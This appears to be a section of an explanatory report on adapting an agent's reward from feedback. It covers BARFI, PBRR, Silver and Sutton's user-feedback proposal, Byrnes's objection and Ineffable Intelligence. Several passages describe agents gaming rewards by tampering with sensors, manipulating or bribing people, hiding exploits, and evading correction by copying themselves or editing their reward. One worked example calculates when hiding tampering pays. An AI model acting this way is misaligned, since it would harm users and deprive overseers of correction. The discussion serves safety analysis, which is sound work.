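Repeatedly updating the reward narrows the gap, because each new round of comparisons includes the latest agent's behaviour. But this corrects the reward only after the agent has exploited it, and only if someone compares the exploit with better behaviour. PARL, one of the methods with a convergence proof, is designed to account for this in advance by including in its meta-gradient how a change in the reward would alter the behaviour that people compare.

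### When feedback is sparse, late or wrong

In the successful repairs, the feedback came from the true reward or from a program that used it, and covered the behaviour that had gone wrong. The agents also trained in simulation, where they could exploit a bad reward without hurting anyone.

Sparse feedback affects the outer loop as well as the agent. In BARFI's grid world, the task reward is zero everywhere except at the goal. If the agent circles the centre in every recorded episode, the task returns and the estimated meta-gradient are all zero. The outer loop then has no evidence against the bonus until the agent reaches the goal by chance. A roughly correct proxy reduces the amount of feedback needed. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the proxy with a random neural network, which carries no information about the task, PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato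 grid.

Delays in correcting the reward give the agent time to exploit it. In CartPole and the grid world, BARFI's agents trained on the uncorrected sum for 150 episodes before the reward first changed. In the traffic task, PBRR's agents took about 8 million steps between corrections. An agent controlling real motorway traffic or treating a real patient could do serious harm in that time.

After the last correction, the reward no longer changes, and further training can over-optimise it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by training new agents on their repaired rewards for longer than the repair process had trained its agents. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually fell in the insulin task. They advise training new agents for no longer than agents were trained during the repair.

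Random mistakes in the feedback do less harm than consistent ones because they partly cancel out. In the tomato grid, PBRR tolerated slightly noisier comparisons but did worse when the noise doubled. Doubling the noise meant that if the program had previously judged a pair correctly 90% of the time, it now did so only 75% of the time.

PBRR can preserve a flaw in the proxy reward if the person comparing runs consistently makes the same mistake as the proxy. Suppose a person watching the tomato grid prefers the run in which the agent stays at the sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered. PBRR then counts the proxy's ranking of that pair as correct, and the λ₁ penalty discourages any change to the sprinkler's reward. More comparisons from the same person would only strengthen the error.

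## The 2025 proposal to adapt an agent's reward from user feedback

In most of the successful repairs, the feedback came from a simulator. Silver and Sutton suggest collecting it instead from an agent's users as the agent works.

Silver and Sutton object that experts usually judge a language model's answer before anyone has acted on it, so the reward reflects what the experts expect to happen. A model trained this way can't discover a strategy that experts fail to appreciate. They want rewards to come from consequences instead, such as a user's resting heart rate or a student's exam results, and call these grounded rewards. A person can also give a grounded reward by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty, but not by approving the recipe in advance.

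No single signal suits every user, so Silver and Sutton outline a neural network that computes the reward. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs one number. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Users also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback is used to adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as bi-level optimisation, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals at the lower level.

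Suppose a fitness assistant has the reward

r = w₁ × (thousands of steps) + w₂ × (hours of sleep)

and both weights are 1. A late-evening run adds 4,000 steps and costs two hours of sleep, so it raises the reward by 2 and the assistant recommends it. The user complains of being tired, and the outer loop raises w₂ to 3. The same run now lowers the reward by 2, so the assistant learns to stop recommending it. One complaint has changed what the assistant learns from every later measurement. This is how Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can direct a large amount of autonomous learning.

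In a footnote, they add that user feedback can be seen as the agent's single overall reward, which the system maximises by constructing and optimising an intrinsic reward. This is the optimal reward problem of 2009, with user feedback in place of fitness. The footnote cites a 2004 paper on intrinsic motivation by Chentanez, Barto and Singh. Barto and Singh later wrote the 2009 paper with Lewis.

Silver and Sutton base their safety argument on the same loop. They write that trial and error can often correct a misaligned reward step by step. Their example is the thought experiment in which an AI turns the whole Earth into paperclips. If people showed concern, the system could change the reward before it used up the planet's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits a loophole. They concede that, as with people, nothing guarantees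 perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

Silver and Sutton give no algorithm for adapting the reward and report no experiment on it. The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* lists some of the open questions, including which observations should become rewards and which signal should take priority when two conflict. The basic training method is also open. The system could train the network to predict the user's satisfaction, as developers train reward models, or adjust the network until an agent trained on its rewards satisfies the user. The second method, which BARFI uses with a task reward in place of user satisfaction, fits the footnote better.

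### Byrnes's objection

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that the plan would produce agents indifferent to whether people live or die. Byrnes, who works on aligning reinforcement learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably be of this kind.

He begins with how individual rewards can fail. An agent rewarded for a user's steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise endlessly. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results in five years could accumulate money and make copies of itself in case they proved useful, or bribe the examiner. Adding human feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to force or manipulate people into giving good feedback.

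The description of the bi-level version is brief, so Byrnes says he is guessing at its design. He imagines two buttons, "good" and "bad", that train a small learner inside the reward function, which sets the weights on 100 measurements, such as the user's body mass index or a company's profits. He argues that if every setting of the weights leads a capable agent to dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

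Developers today train an agent, look at what it does, and change the reward if they dislike the result. In his other main argument, Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and then fail, because an agent that is good enough at planning will anticipate a correction and work around it like any other obstacle. He compares this to packing a lunch because you expect the cafeteria to be closed. Such an agent might hide what it is doing, or copy itself to somewhere its developers can't reach. Silver and Sutton's outer loop automates this cycle of inspection and repair, so it would have the same weakness.

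The fitness assistant has a motive to hide the paint shaker only because it counts future rewards. Suppose w₁ is 1 per thousand steps, the shaker adds 50,000 steps a day, and honest encouragement adds 2,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, using the shaker forever is worth 50/0.01, or 5,000. If the user finds out and the outer loop corrects the reward so that only real steps count, the future is worth 200. The assistant would therefore gain by hiding the shaker as long as doing so reduced its total discounted reward by less than 4,800.

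The agent doesn't need to care about the reward signal for this to happen. A planning agent evaluates its plans with a learned value function, and the reward corrects that function only after the agent has acted. This is usually soon enough, but if the plan is to escape or to edit the reward, the correction comes too late. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with an addiction take a medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward to match their values.

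Byrnes considers rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. This might remove the agent's motive to resist correction, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. (An outer loop that selects for later results could also bring the long horizon back, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.) The good behaviour of language models doesn't reassure him, because he thinks they mostly pick it up from human writing, and an agent that learns almost everything from reward would lack that source. He thinks a safe reward function and training environment probably exist, but that nobody yet knows what they are.

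### The case for the proposal

Silver gave a fuller account in an April 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. The presenter, Hannah Fry, pointed out that an agent told to minimise a person's resting heart rate could achieve that goal perfectly by reducing it to zero. Silver answered that people's feedback would change the measure. A system might begin with heart rate and add anxiety once the user said it mattered too. He said a system whose overall goal was human well-being would make fewer paperclips when people became distressed. He added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers", and said making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research.

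The best argument for the proposal is that a fixed reward stays wrong however much people complain. In simulation, outer loops have repaired deliberately harmful rewards. A user would also notice many of Byrnes's examples. Someone whose step tracker is on a paint shaker will probably complain, and the outer loop can then reduce the weight on steps or require better evidence of them.

A defender could add that an assistant starts out too weak to deceive or coerce anyone, so it will get bad feedback whenever it annoys its user and might learn to avoid such behaviour before it becomes capable. Byrnes answers that a chess program learns early that losing its queen is bad, but a strong one still discovers when to sacrifice it. To be capable, an agent has to keep looking for strategies that its early experience counted against.

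Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025. In an earlier talk that Byrnes quotes, he questioned the fear of AI, asking whether the threat is a property of AIs, which "don't even exist yet", or something people project onto them. Byrnes objects that Silver and Sutton's own chapter reasons about future AIs from their algorithms, and that people can reason about their motives the same way. Sutton also disagrees with most safety researchers about the goal. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued in 2023 that it may one day be desirable, even necessary, to grant advanced agents autonomy. On that view, an agent that resists correction is not necessarily a failure.

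### Is every available reward bad?

Byrnes's premise has to be that every reward that makes a capable agent useful also makes it dangerous. Taken literally, the premise is false, because an agent has no reason to do anything if all 100 weights are zero.

For a weighted sum of measurements, this is easy to show under one condition. Suppose the agent can tamper with every sensor, and that each signal reads higher under tampering (Tᵢ) than under any honest plan (Hᵢ). Then for any positive weights,

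Σ wᵢTᵢ > Σ wᵢHᵢ

and tampering wins whatever the outer loop does. With the fitness assistant, changing w₂ from 1 to 3 stopped the late runs, but it makes no difference to the paint shaker, which costs no sleep. Setting w₁ to zero would remove the shaker's appeal along with any reason to encourage walking.

A neural network can do more than weight its inputs. For example, it could stop counting steps at 10,000 a day. But if the user walks 6,000 steps alone and 8,000 with encouragement, an agent that fakes steps by shaking the device still scores higher, with 10,000. The network could also ignore steps that come without a raised heart rate, so the agent would have to fake both signals. An assistant that can only send messages may be unable to do that, but one that controls the user's devices might do so easily. Whether a reward is safe therefore depends on what the agent can do, and a reward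 that passed every test with one agent could fail with its successor.

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that such failures will return in future agents because their rewards are written in code, not in natural language. This argument applies less to Silver and Sutton's network, which could be a language model that interprets "steps" in the user's messages as walking. But the agent can then try to mislead that model, as policies have done with the judges that apply rubrics. Byrnes thinks that putting a learning algorithm inside the reward changes how agents exploit it but doesn't stop them from doing so.

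Byrnes also has a more specific reason to doubt that this space contains a good reward. He suspects that human kindness depends on an innate reward that responds to what a person is thinking as well as to what they do. The network in the proposal receives only the agent's interactions, so it would give the same reward to a sincere agent and to one that behaves identically while waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. A network that also received the agent's internal computations might tell them apart, but that would be a different design, and nobody knows how to write the reward he has in mind.

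So the premise holds for simple sums and an agent that controls its sensors, but is unproven for richer networks. The objection doesn't depend entirely on this premise, because even if a good reward exists, the outer loop has to find it using feedback that the agent can influence.

### How the conditions differ from earlier experiments

| | Systems that worked | The proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's life | Usually many fresh starts in simulation | One continuing life with a real user |
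| The outer score | Computed automatically, often after every episode | Occasional reports of satisfaction |
| How the agent can affect the score | By doing the task or exploiting a flaw in the score | Also by persuading, pressuring or misleading the user |
| Cost of a bad reward | Usually a wasted training run | Possible harm to the user or others |

LIRPG, STACX and FRODO all adapted during one training run, so having a single continuing life does not in itself prevent adaptation. But their games restarted after every loss, and the agent kept receiving a score whether or not it played well. A user whose health has been damaged by an assistant can't start again, and a user who loses patience with it may stop giving feedback.

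Occasional feedback is also a weak signal. Suppose a user rates the assistant once a day, the ratings vary by about one point for unrelated reasons, and a better reward would raise the average by 0.2. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the number of days n spent on each reward must satisfy

2 × √(2/n) = 0.2

which gives n = 200. Comparing two rewards would take more than a year, and the 2009 search compared 3,240. Meanwhile, a tracker that reports once a minute gives the inner learner 10,080 readings a week, so it has plenty of time to find a flaw between corrections.

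Feedback in words helps a good deal here, because a comment such as "I'm exhausted, and the late runs are why" identifies which weight to change, while a rating of 4 out of 10 does not. A company could also pool its users. With 400 similar people, half on each reward, the same comparison would take one day. But the company would then be selecting versions of an agent by how users respond to them, which could favour versions that change their users, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site.

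Silver and Sutton suggest that the slowness of real-world experience may naturally slow AI self-improvement. It would also slow the outer loop, since some effects of bad advice take months to appear.

The fitness assistant differs most from these earlier systems in its access to its judge. A capture-the-flag agent could raise its outer score only by winning matches, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a program to make the comparisons. Language models trained against a judge are a closer match, because their answers can flatter or mislead it. The assistant would talk every day to the person whose satisfaction it depends on. It could raise that satisfaction by improving the user's health, lowering their expectations, or reporting progress that hasn't happened. The outer loop would reinforce all three equally unless the user could tell them apart.

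An experiment could test this by comparing simulated users' satisfaction with their true health, which would be hidden from both loops. It could also vary how often users respond and how easily they are persuaded, to find out when step-by-step correction stops working.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment Europe had seen. Sovereign AI, a British government fund, has also invested. The company aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning.

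Several people who joined in September have worked on outer loops. Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning, helped create LIRPG, Learned Policy Gradient and DiscoRL. Wojciech Czarnecki worked on the capture-the-flag agents, and Alexandre Laterre worked on the second value function that corrects a bias in meta-gradients. In the abstract of a November 2025 talk, Silver (2025, *The Era of Experience*) gave DiscoRL as an example of the new era, but DiscoRL did not test whether feedback can correct a reward.

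Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the planned system from an investor's point of view as a "superlearner" that will discover all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training on human data. If it learns in simulated worlds, it could have the restarts and frequent scores that helped earlier systems. But it would lack the human writing from which, in Byrnes's view, language models get most of their good behaviour, so its good behaviour would depend more on the reward.

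The company does not appear to have published how it will set that reward or whether users will be able to change it. When Kahn asked about the new hires, Ineffable confirmed them and declined to comment further.
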